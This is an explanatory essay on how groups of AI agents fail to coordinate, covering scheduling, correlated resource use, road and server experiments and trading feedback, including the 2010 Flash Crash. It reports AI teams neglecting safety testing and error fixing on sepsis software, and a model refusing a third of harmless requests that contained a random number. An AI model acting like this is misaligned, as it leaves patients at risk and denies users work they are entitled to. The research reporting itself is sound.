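Giving one agent all the information reduces users' privacy. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), five assistants with private calendars arrange meetings, moving existing commitments where necessary. When some commitments were more disruptive to move than others, the seven models scheduled between 77% and 84% of their meetings. A simple program that collects how disruptive each slot would be for each participant and picks the least disruptive one scheduled all of them, but it requires every participant to disclose that information.

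GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little about its users' calendars and caused far more avoidable disruption than any other model. It mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6% of the messages that Zou and colleagues audited, compared with 29% for other models, so the other agents had little basis for sharing the burden fairly. An assistant could say that a slot is hard to move without saying why, which would reveal much less than sharing the whole calendar.

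More messaging did not reliably help. Zou and colleagues found that the number of messages did not predict lower costs. In the clinic, Opus 5's teams did 11.5 points better when they could not message one another and relied on shared patient notes.

In a market, a single coordinator isn't clearly ideal. A buyer may reasonably want an agent that doesn't also serve the seller, since a lower price helps the buyer at the seller's expense. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market where agents for customers and businesses search, negotiate and trade.

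### Diffusion of responsibility

The idle agents in the token-budget teams resemble bystanders who each assume somebody else will call for help. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it in teams that all worked for the same client, so competing users could not be the cause.

In the main task, a project manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model, wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The teams' software caught a smaller share of cases than software written by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less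 for two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so capability does not predict the size of the gap.

Teams tested the complete software less often, noticed fewer dangerous errors and were less likely to fix those they noticed. After Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the average gap on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4. The link between the behaviours and the gap was much weaker on the news task. The model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels. Because the two goals conflict, a team that missed more patients usually saved more money, so the score measures caution rather than overall quality.

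Peer review and group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with power to change any agent's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

### How far the remedies go

A lead also helped with the token budget. In tests by Paliskara and colleagues, teams with a lead beat the leaderless team at every team size, whether the lead controlled all the jobs or only gave advice. In the hardest merge-queue scenario, however, adding a lead without guidance lowered Opus 5's score from 65% to 38% and Sonnet 5's from 55% to 44%. A priority order from the release manager helped there. With that order and no lead, Opus 5's agents reached 97% and Sonnet 5's reached 67%. Sonnet 5's agents reached 95% when the agent with the least important fix also had instructions to stand down.

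In the group bookings, letting only a lead place the order worked no better than rerunning the failed cases. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs and 62% of Sonnet 5's, compared with 46% and 30% for a rerun. The right remedy depends on whether a team lacks a decision, a shared ranking or a message that someone has already sent.

Some of the teams given a remedy beat the coordinator, but this doesn't show that separate agents are better, because the teams had instructions that the coordinators lacked. The lead agent on the token budget was told to put tokens where they would do the most good, while the coordinator was asked to do its best for everyone. The coordinators in the merge queue and the clinic might also have improved just as much if they had been given the teams' extra instructions.

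Who can apply these remedies depends on who controls the agents, which is also the basis on which Reid and colleagues classify multi-agent systems. A company can appoint a lead for its staff's agents, but strangers sharing a booking site would have to agree on one. The site can refuse an order until the agent placing it has read its messages, even without knowing who built that agent or whom it serves.

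## Similar agents making the same choice at once

In the dining philosophers problem, deadlock occurs when all the philosophers make the same move at once, and agents that share roads or servers can fail for the same reason. If a thousand agents run on the same model and read the same traffic report, they may all choose the road that looks emptier and fill it.

Similarity between agents can also be useful. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which covers about 53,000 games, two copies of a model did well when both gained by making the same choice, but badly when they had to make different choices. Sharing a scarce resource usually requires agents to choose differently.

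### The El Farol bar

The economist W. Brian Arthur invented the standard example, named after a bar in Santa Fe. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) describes a version in which 100 people decide separately each week whether to go to the bar. They can't talk beforehand, and they know only how many people came in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up.

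If everyone expects a quiet night at a bar, they all go and it is packed. If they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. Any forecast that everyone shares is therefore wrong, however well informed they are. Kets concludes in *The Costs of Miscoordination* that attendance can settle down only if people continue to differ from one another.

Arthur simulated 100 people and gave each a few randomly chosen rules for forecasting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person acted on whichever of their rules had recently been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average converged to 60. If 70% of the rules in use predicted a crowd for a while, only about 30 people came. Rules that predicted about 30 then became the more accurate ones, so people switched to them and came back.

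This correction depends on variety in people's forecasts. If every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week. If everyone had the same set of rules, they would all use the same one, and attendance would be either 0 or 100. Arthur doubted that more intelligent forecasting would change his results much.

### The minority game

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) simplifies the El Farol bar problem. An odd number of agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each agent remembers which side won the last m rounds and has at least two strategies. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible history of those m rounds, and the agent uses whichever of its strategies would have done best so far.

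If agents remember the last two rounds (m = 2), there are four possible histories and 2⁴ = 16 possible tables that assign a choice to each history. If 301 agents have two tables each, about 38 agents hold any given table. When a table has been doing well, many of its holders use it at the same time and so choose the same side. Moro's *The Minority Game* reports that the swings in attendance are then far larger than if every agent tossed a coin. With m = 7, agents rarely share a table, and the swings are smaller than with coin tosses. With much longer memories, the swings are about the same as with coin tosses. So agents that never communicate can divide a resource better than chance would, as long as their strategies differ enough.

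### How correlation makes demand swing

Suppose each of N agents requests a resource with probability p. Let Xᵢ be 1 if agent i sends a request and 0 if it doesn't, so that total demand is A = X₁ + … + X_N. The variance of A is its average squared distance from its mean. Each Xᵢ has variance p(1 − p). If any two agents' choices have correlation r, the covariance of each pair is r · p(1 − p), and there are N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Adding these up gives

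Var(A) = N p(1 − p) + N(N − 1) r p(1 − p) = N p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1) r].

Now let 100 agents each send a request half the time to a service that can handle 60 at once.

- **With r = 0**, the variance is 25 and the standard deviation is 5. Demand exceeds 60 in about 2% of rounds.
- **With r = 0.5**, the variance is 25 × 50.5 = 1,262.5 and the standard deviation is about 36. How often the service overloads now depends on what connects the agents' choices. Suppose there is one public coin toss, which each agent follows with probability 0.71, tossing its own coin otherwise. This makes r = 0.5. About 85 agents send requests when the public coin comes up heads and about 15 when it comes up tails, so the service overloads in half of all rounds and is mostly idle in the rest.

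If each agent sends a request half the time, testing one agent alone would not reveal whether the agents' choices are independent or correlated. Even a tiny correlation matters in a large population. With 10,000 agents, a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of agents makes the standard deviation of the total number of requests about ten times as large as it would be if the agents chose independently.

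A coordinator can improve on independent choice by admitting exactly 60 of the 100 agents. Their choices are then slightly negatively correlated, with r = −1/(N − 1), and the variance of the total is zero.

The formula describes how much the number of requests varies around its average, not whether that average is within the service's capacity. If each agent sends a request 90% of the time, a service that can handle 60 requests per round is overloaded in almost every round, even with r = 0.

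### The warning that emptied a road

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a daily commute with 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Drivers choose between two identical roads, and a road takes 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of the N drivers use it. An even split, which gives everyone a 60-minute trip, is both the equilibrium and the optimum, so no toll is needed.

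Each agent saw the roads it had taken and its travel times for the previous five days, and was instructed to consider how others might react to the same information. Ezaki and colleagues varied the daily broadcast and ran each version ten times for 60 days.

| Daily broadcast | Average trip (median run) | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all changed roads every day |
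| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | About 70% chose the road that had been quicker |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | Split fairly evenly |
| The tip plus a warning | 95 minutes | About 96% used the same road |

The one-sentence warning told agents that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. The agents avoided the recommended road, which stayed almost empty. When 47 agents used one road and 3 used the other, the trip on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would have taken 26.4 minutes, about 69 minutes less. Hardly any switched, even when Ezaki and colleagues extended the runs to 100 days.

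That switch would also have shortened the trip by 1.6 minutes for each of the other 46 agents on the crowded road and lengthened it by 1.6 minutes for each of the three on the empty road. Switching was therefore in both the agent's own interest and the group's, whereas the two conflict on Pigou's and Braess's roads. The agents lost time because they all made the same wrong guess about one another. When the warning also included yesterday's travel times, which showed that the other road had been faster, the average fell only to 86 minutes.

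Other models reacted less strongly. The warning added about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither stuck to one road in the same way. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before answering, its average under the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning level, crowded onto one road even when given the tip without the warning, and its trips took about 90 minutes. The instruction to think about other drivers' reactions may have encouraged this behaviour, but Ezaki and colleagues did not test prompts without it.

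### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also paid 240 people to play the game in groups of 20. Their trips averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw yesterday's travel times and 61.8 when they saw the tip and the warning, about the same as if they had chosen roads by coin toss. Some people usually took the recommended road, and others usually avoided it. In contrast, 98 of 100 GPT agents, also in groups of 20, took the recommended road less than a tenth of the time.

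Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT agents, and everyone saw the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI but not how many.

| Group | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 people, 5 agents | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 people, 10 agents | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 5 people, 15 agents | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

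People learned to use the road that the agents avoided, choosing it 91% of the time in the groups with 15 agents. That helped everyone, but the benefit was limited because 15 agents on one road take 80 minutes even if all five people use the other. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (2026) finds the same limit in theory. On its two-route network, rational players can fully offset a herd that makes up no more than half of the population.

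People who shared the roads with 15 agents saved about 18 minutes per trip compared with people in the all-human groups. This was a beneficial side effect of the agents, whose own users would have borne the delays from crowding. The mixed groups' average of 71 minutes was much better than the 96 minutes in groups of 20 agents, but it doesn't show this difference because it combines 44-minute trips for people with 80-minute trips for agents.

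### Nine jobs and two servers

The drivers had to guess what others would do. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested agents that received only facts about the resource. Sixteen agents each have one job to finish before a deadline and can send it to server A or server B. Server A fails and then recovers, but the status report is two rounds out of date and still lists it as down.

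In the main test, nine jobs remain and there is one round left. A can finish six jobs and B can finish two. All nine agents learn that A has just completed a job, and their instructions say that a recovered server stays up. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs that finish is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

Sending seven jobs to server A and two to server B would finish eight. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 sent nearly every job to A, so six finished, three missed the deadline and B sat idle. Claude Opus 5.5 did the same apart from a few refusals. If eight agents choose A, the ninth has a six-in-nine chance of finishing there but would be certain to finish on B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but favoured B, the smaller one, and finished 4.9 jobs on average.

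Hiding the news about A would not be a good remedy, because Sol's groups finished only 2.1 jobs without it. Telling agents that nine of them were competing did not help much either. Haiku still chose A every time, and Luna chose A more often with one layout of the status report and less often with another.

All nine agents had identical prompts, so their answers were like nine draws from the same set of probabilities. Such a group does best when each agent chooses A with probability 0.74, which finishes 7.4 jobs on average. Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without saying what it was for. In one version all nine agents had the same number, and in another each had a different one. Both versions used the same set of prompts, grouped differently.

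| Jobs finished, on average | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

In a related test, Sol agents with a number below 0.7 never chose B, while two thirds of those with a higher number did. This suggests that when nine agents have different numbers, a few usually have one above 0.7, so B gets some of the work, whereas agents that all have the same number tend to choose the same server. Sol sent 74% of its requests to A when groups shared a number and 73% when they did not. In the variance formula, giving agents different numbers barely changed p but lowered r.

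The numbers made no difference to Haiku and almost none to Luna. Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. Crowding does no harm if there is enough capacity or time. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with a second round before the deadline, Haiku still sent everything to A and lost nothing.

### Does more intelligence make overload worse?

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) argues that more sophisticated agents overload a scarce resource more often. He tested seven agents sharing a resource that had room for one to six of them. The agents were built on old, very small language models (124 to 410 million parameters). Each model received recent demand as a list of digits and gave probabilities for the next digit. Separate code added up the probabilities that demand would stay within capacity, adjusted the total for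 the agent's tendency to follow or oppose its forecast, and used the result in a random draw to decide whether the agent requested access. In the more sophisticated versions, code also changed this tendency as agents won or lost, and grouped similar agents into "tribes".

The simplest version had the least overload when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, but the most elaborate versions had almost none when there was room for more than half. Johnson's claim therefore depends on how much room there is, which the title indicates only with the word "can".

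Even the conditional claim needs care. In the simplest version, each agent tosses an independent coin, with the chance of a request set to capacity divided by the number of agents, so the coins are tuned to a capacity that the language models never see. The steps up in sophistication add different models, a learning rule and a grouping rule, so none of them simply replaces a weaker model with a stronger one. Johnson wrote both rules, and he leaves open whether agents would form such groups on their own. He argues reasonably that small models are realistic for cars and medical devices that work offline, but shopping and coding agents use much larger ones.

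The scoring is also a problem because an agent wins a point by staying away from an overloaded resource. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of rounds, even though the resource was overloaded in 92% of them. An agent that requests the resource can win only when there is no overload, so most of these wins came from not using it.

Johnson cites *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) for evidence on larger models. In that study, four agents shared a resource with room for two. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models from the same companies and 31.25% for agents deciding by independent coin tosses.

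This does compare stronger models with weaker ones, but Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in other ways, including the agents' personalities, and they report no margins of error. Personality had a very large effect. Three agents sharing a resource with room for one overloaded it in 25% of rounds when all were risk-averse and in 89% when all were optimists.

Mori and Johnson use the variance formula to explain overload as a result of correlated reasoning. In these three-agent runs, however, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated, though correlation is a weak measure when agents send requests nearly every round. Frequent requests would be enough to cause overload even if the agents chose independently. If three agents each send a request 80% of the time, a resource that can handle only one request per round is overloaded in about 90% of rounds.

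Their scoring rule is the same as Johnson's and encourages this. With three agents and room for one, if each agent tries to use the resource with probability p, the expected number of winners is 3p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where overload occurs in half of all rounds. The coin-toss baseline uses p = 1/3, where overload occurs in 26% of rounds. A group that scored well would therefore look much less safe than the baseline.

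The two road tests with extra reasoning are better evidence because they keep the model the same. Extra reasoning reduced crowding for GPT-5.4 mini and increased it for GPT-6 Luna. More intelligence can make overload worse, but there is no good evidence that it usually does.

### What makes similar agents choose differently

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes the smallest version of the problem. Two agents each choose one of two actions and score only if their choices differ. If they have the same policy, the same information and no source of randomness, they always choose the same action and never score. If each draws a string of random bits and they compare strings, the agent with the higher string can take the first action and the other agent can take the second.

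**Private randomness** is the most direct remedy, and engineers already use it when they make programs wait a random time before retrying a failed request. It works only if each agent's randomness is independent of the others'. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of four agents a task in which a third of them should take part. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as independent draws when each agent had its own random identifier. When a group shared one identifier, all four agents made the same choice about 90% of the time.

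Giving agents different identifiers did not always stop them from making the same choice. Some common identifiers begin with the time they were created, so identifiers created together start with the same digits. Sol and Gemini agents mostly took part when their identifier's value was low, and with these time-based identifiers more than 90% of agents took part. Telling agents to choose randomly and independently also helped only partly. When agents shared an identifier, 61% of Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups were still unanimous.

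But when each agent had a private random number and was told that a third should take part, Sol, Gemini and Luna followed the number in all 768 answers. Luna had made almost no use of such a number in the server test, where it wasn't told what share of agents should choose each server. It is probably safest to have ordinary software draw the number and make the choice, as Ezaki and colleagues suggest.

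Someone still has to set the probability that each agent sends a request, which requires knowing the service's capacity and the number of agents. Setting average demand equal to capacity causes frequent overloads. If 100 agents each send a request with probability 0.6 to a service with room for 60, the service overloads in 46% of rounds. Lowering the probability to 0.5 reduces this to 2% but leaves ten places empty on average. An agent that sends a request regardless of its draw will then nearly always find room, so users have a reason to cheat unless the service makes the draw itself.

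Giving agents **varied information** can also reduce congestion. In groups of 20 driver agents, Ezaki and colleagues gave some the tip and the warning and gave the rest the previous day's travel times. The average trip took 71 minutes when no agents saw the warning, 65 when five did, 80 when 15 did and 95 when all 20 did. Warning a few agents helps because they avoid the road that too many of the others choose. An operator who misjudges how many to warn, or how they will react, can easily make congestion worse.

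Giving agents different information can also produce several herds instead of one. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of one small model played a version of the El Farol game. The group generally did worse when agents saw more of one another's past choices. With the amount of information fixed, the group did worst when it was split into two clusters and agents mainly saw choices from their own cluster.

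The format of information also affects whether agents synchronize, and the effect depends on the model. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries of one another's positions but not when they read histograms. Under the stronger of two settings, Claude agents synchronized with histograms but not with numerical summaries. An operator therefore can't choose one format that prevents synchronization among every company's agents.

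**Varied models** are the least tested remedy. Ezaki and colleagues have not yet tested groups that mix models, and different companies' models can be surprisingly alike. Given the same identifiers, GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time, whereas independent choices would have matched about 53% of the time. GPT, Claude and Gemini drivers all became less likely to take the recommended road after reading the warning. Even if mixing helps, a user can't control how many others choose the same agent.

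**Assigned roles** let similar agents make different choices without relying on chance. Yuan and colleagues removed the randomness from their agents' answers and had them compete to divide a resource. Agents with identical descriptions succeeded 0.7% of the time, and numbering them raised this to 92.7%. A company can easily number its own agents, but on a public website, agents from different companies might all claim the same number, so the site would have to assign them.

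## Feedback between trading agents in markets

Trading programs react to prices that other programs' orders change many times a second, whereas the drivers in the shared-warning experiment reacted once a day to reports of the previous day's traffic. Every order responds to the latest price and helps set the next one, so one trader's effect on another can return to the first trader amplified.

### Two booksellers

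In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen described on his blog how two Amazon sellers were each asking more than $1.7 million for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. He followed the prices for several days and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then set its own at 1.270589 times the first's. A full round multiplied both prices by

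0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.27.

At that rate, a $100 book costs more than $20 million after 52 days. The higher price reached $23.7 million before the first seller cut its own price to about $106.

Each rule is reasonable if the other seller's price doesn't change. Eisen guessed that the first seller had a copy and wanted to charge slightly less, while the second had none and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in. Neither rule had an upper limit. The mistake did little harm because nobody had to buy at those prices, and used copies cost about $35.

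### How one sale leads to another

On an exchange, people who want to buy post offers in an order book. Suppose the book for a stock holds offers to buy 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.90 and 100 at $9.80. A trader who sells 200 shares at once uses up the first two offers, so the best remaining offer is $9.80, 2% lower than before. If another trader's program sells whenever the price falls by 2%, it now sells too and uses up the third offer.

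Let g be the further fall, in per cent, that programs cause by selling in response to a 1% fall. An initial fall of d per cent then grows to

d(1 + g + g² + …) = d/(1 − g),

provided that g is below 1. With g = 0.5 the fall doubles. If g is 1 or more, the fall continues until something else stops it, such as new buyers or a halt in trading. Buyers who like a bargain reduce g, and in most markets they keep it small.

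More agents with the same selling rule raise g. If every 100 agents add 0.2 to g, a 1% fall becomes 1.25% with 100 agents, 2.5% with 300 and 5% with 400. The fourth hundred adds 2.5 percentage points to the fall, ten times as much as the first hundred. Testing one agent, or even a hundred, would therefore give little warning of what 400 might do.

### When a fall in price becomes a real loss

A lower price is usually just a pecuniary externality, but it can destroy value when it forces people to sell.

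Suppose Ben owns 1,000 shares at $100 each and borrowed half the money to buy them. His lender requires his stake to stay at or above 40% of the shares' value. Ana's agent sells a large holding, and the price falls to $80. Ben's shares are now worth $80,000 and he owes $50,000, so his stake is $30,000, or 37.5%. The lender makes a margin call, which is a demand for more money. If Ben has none, he has to sell $5,000 worth of shares. If his sale and others like it push the price down to $75, he has to sell about $7,000 more.

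Without the loan, Ben could have waited for the price to recover. Suppose the shares are worth $100 to anyone who can hold them for a year. If such a person buys them from Ben at $80, the buyer gains the $20 a share that Ben loses. But everyone who could hold them that long may be short of cash at the same time, for the same reason as Ben. If Ben then sells at $80 to someone to whom the shares are worth only $85, he loses $20 a share and the buyer gains $5, for a net loss of $15 a share. The objective of Ana's agent does not include any of these gains or losses.

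A stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, has a similar effect without a lender. Investors use these orders to limit their own losses, but each sale pushes the price closer to the level that triggers someone else's order.

These chains of sales are much older than AI. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) examines five crashes that followed very large sales. In 1929, many sellers were investors whose lenders had demanded money. In 1987, many were following portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling more as the market falls. People in the markets had discussed both dangers beforehand, but economists mostly dismissed them because the likely sales looked too small to move the whole market.

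### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. At 2:47 p.m. the Dow Jones index was 9.16% below the previous day's close, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator, and more than half of that fall had come in the previous five minutes. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the futures regulator, published a joint report that autumn. The following account is based on the edited summary of that report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

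Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30, standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When the company had sold on this scale before, it also considered price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time it sold all 75,000 in 20 minutes.

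High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often but avoid holding large positions, were probably among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, trading nearly 140,000 contracts in the process. The sell program's formula counted this volume like any other, so the program sold faster, although long-term buyers had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

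As other buyers became scarce, the fast traders began passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which the official report calls a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, that volume alone would require about 2,400 further sales, 12 times the fast traders' net purchases. The price fell by another 1.7% in those 14 seconds.

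At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders, and the market reopened with an auction like the one that starts each day. Prices steadied and soon began to rise. The sell program kept running until about 2:51, so it sold more than half of its contracts during the recovery.

Meanwhile, a second crisis had begun in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had programs that paused after a large price move. Some of these firms then offered to buy less, and others left the market. Stop-loss orders from small investors arrived when there were almost no buyers. Some trades went through at a penny because market makers that had stopped trading still had token offers to buy in the order book, which they kept there to satisfy a rule that they always quote a price. *The Flash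 Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) quotes figures showing that Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50.

The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. If an investor's stop-loss order had sold at half price, the sale stood because it fell short of that threshold, while someone who owned the same shares and didn't sell lost very little.

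### Did the fast traders change their behaviour?

In another study, *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records of E-mini trades from that day and the three days before, which identified each of more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders. They measured how these accounts' holdings rose and fell with the price from second to second, and tested whether the relationship was different while the price was collapsing.

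The relationship showed no significant change for the fast traders, but it did change for slower intermediaries, who also buy and sell all day but trade much less often. The fast traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 without changing how they traded.

Traders can do harm without changing how they trade. On the three ordinary days, the fast traders made 34% of the sales that used up somebody's standing offer to buy, but 55% of such sales just before the price dropped. They did much the same on 6 May. On a calm day, new offers soon replace the ones they use up, but when offers are scarce, the same habit may help to empty the order book. Their effect on the crash is close to zero by definition if the baseline is their usual trading, but it may have been large compared with a baseline in which they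 stopped selling at 2:41.

### What remains in dispute

The official report gives the large sale a central role in the crash, but Waddell & Reed denied this. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company argued that markets normally absorb trades of that size easily and that the E-mini had rallied while the company was selling. The rally is a reasonable argument against blaming the sale alone.

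Kyle and Obizhaeva's estimates support the same conclusion. From the usual effect of large orders, they calculate that a sale of this size should have lowered the price by 0.61%, but the price fell by 5.12%. They suggest that the speed of the selling may explain some of the difference. If their estimate is roughly right, nearly nine tenths of the fall came from how fast the program sold, how fragile the market already was and how other traders responded.

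In 2015, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the 2010 Flash Crash with large sell orders that he never meant to fill. He later pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, but his plea does not settle how his orders affected the market. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders placed as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and they agree with regulators that a large, badly timed sale in a nervous market is enough to explain it.

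In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage broke down. Arbitrageurs buy an asset in the market where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive. If they stop, a seller in one market can reach only the buyers there.

The cause of the recovery is also uncertain. The official report attributes it to the five-second halt. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a large index fund arrived later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label these trades as late, and prices began to recover at about the same time. They call this finding preliminary and say the halt may also have been necessary.

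Nobody can rerun that afternoon with one trader removed, and researchers cannot see the trading programs' code. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". That seems the safest reading, because the evidence for amplification is much stronger than the evidence for any account of who started the crash.

### Language models that trade alike

The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed formulas. Agents built on language models read news and commentary as well as prices, which gives them another way to end up trading in the same direction. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments.

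In the first, seven models each chose trades in 64 situations. A sensible trader buys when the price is below the share's true value and sells when it is above, so good traders will agree to some extent. Ross and colleagues removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and value, then measured how closely the rest matched between models. The match was closer for pairs of models with higher scores on general tests of ability. Whether the same company had built both models made no significant difference, so mixing suppliers may not add much variety.

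The p-values for the link with ability are 0.001 or lower, but they probably overstate how certain the link is. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers per situation, which removes some of the randomness that would make real trades differ.

The second experiment simulated a market in one share. The share's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to $90 after two thirds. Copies of one model traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. Each copy saw the current price and an imperfect estimate of the true value. The tracking error, which is the average gap between the price and the true value, fell steadily as language models replaced noise traders. With no noise traders left, the error was between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model.

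In the third experiment, all the agents received the same misleading commentary about the share's value in every round. This time, the tracking error rose as language models replaced noise traders. With only language models trading, it was five to seven times as high as with only noise traders. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction under neutral commentary, but under the misleading commentary this fell to 68% of orders for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

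The second and third results are compatible because agents that trade alike pull the price towards whatever they jointly believe. Let F be the true value, and let agent i estimate it as F + b + eᵢ, where b is an error that all the agents share and eᵢ is the agent's own error, with variance σ². If the own errors are independent, the average of N estimates has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/N.

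Adding agents averages out their individual errors but not the error they share, b, just as correlated requests to a server don't average out. When the agents have sound information, b is near zero and their agreement brings the price close to the asset's true value. If they all read the same misleading commentary, b is large and their agreement holds the price at the wrong level, which noise traders would not do because they have no shared belief.

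The title's claim about better models has weaker support. In the first experiment, stronger models resembled one another more, but each simulated market contained copies of only one model, so resemblance between different models could not affect the results. Sonnet, the strongest of the three models by the study's scores, did worst under misleading commentary, and Gemini, the weakest, did best. That order fits the claim, but three models with three runs per condition are too few to establish a trend.

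### Agents that sell into a fall

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied feedback from prices more directly. They first asked three models what to do with a holding of 300 shares after various price changes. Without any news, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases where the price had just fallen by 6% and the holding was already losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes bought after a fall, but sold in up to a third of cases where the holding was losing money.

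Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market for a share that is always worth $100. Value traders buy whenever the price is below $100, and each sale moves the price more when the market is volatile. Each agent makes a decision every four minutes, using the probabilities measured for one of the models. In the main test, an outside seller sells 220,000 shares in five minutes. Without agents, this lowers the price by 9.2%, about the size of the 2010 fall.

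The price fell by 17.3% with 400 agents that traded like DeepSeek, by 13.8% with 200 and by 23.7% with 800. It fell by 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents, and Luna agents made no difference. The 17.3% figure therefore describes only one of the three models, and the effect depends on whether a model tends to sell when prices fall. The people the DeepSeek agents traded for also ended up 6.9% behind investors who had kept their shares.

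The price fell further, by 35.9%, when the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, because they sold again before value traders could absorb the first sales. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders limited the fall to 11.2%. Mixing all three models limited it to 12.8%, mainly because a third of the agents traded like Luna and kept their holdings.

The 400 agents hold 120,000 shares worth $12 million, in a market about as deep as a thinly traded stock's. It would take many more agents to produce the same effect on a large company's shares. When Wang and Saxena doubled the number of value traders, the large sale lowered the price by 4.6% without the agents and 8.6% with them.

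### Halts and loss limits

Wang and Saxena tested controls that work outside the language model, so that no agent has to decide to stop through its own reasoning. The table shows the average maximum fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents. The smaller sale is 120,000 shares over ten minutes.

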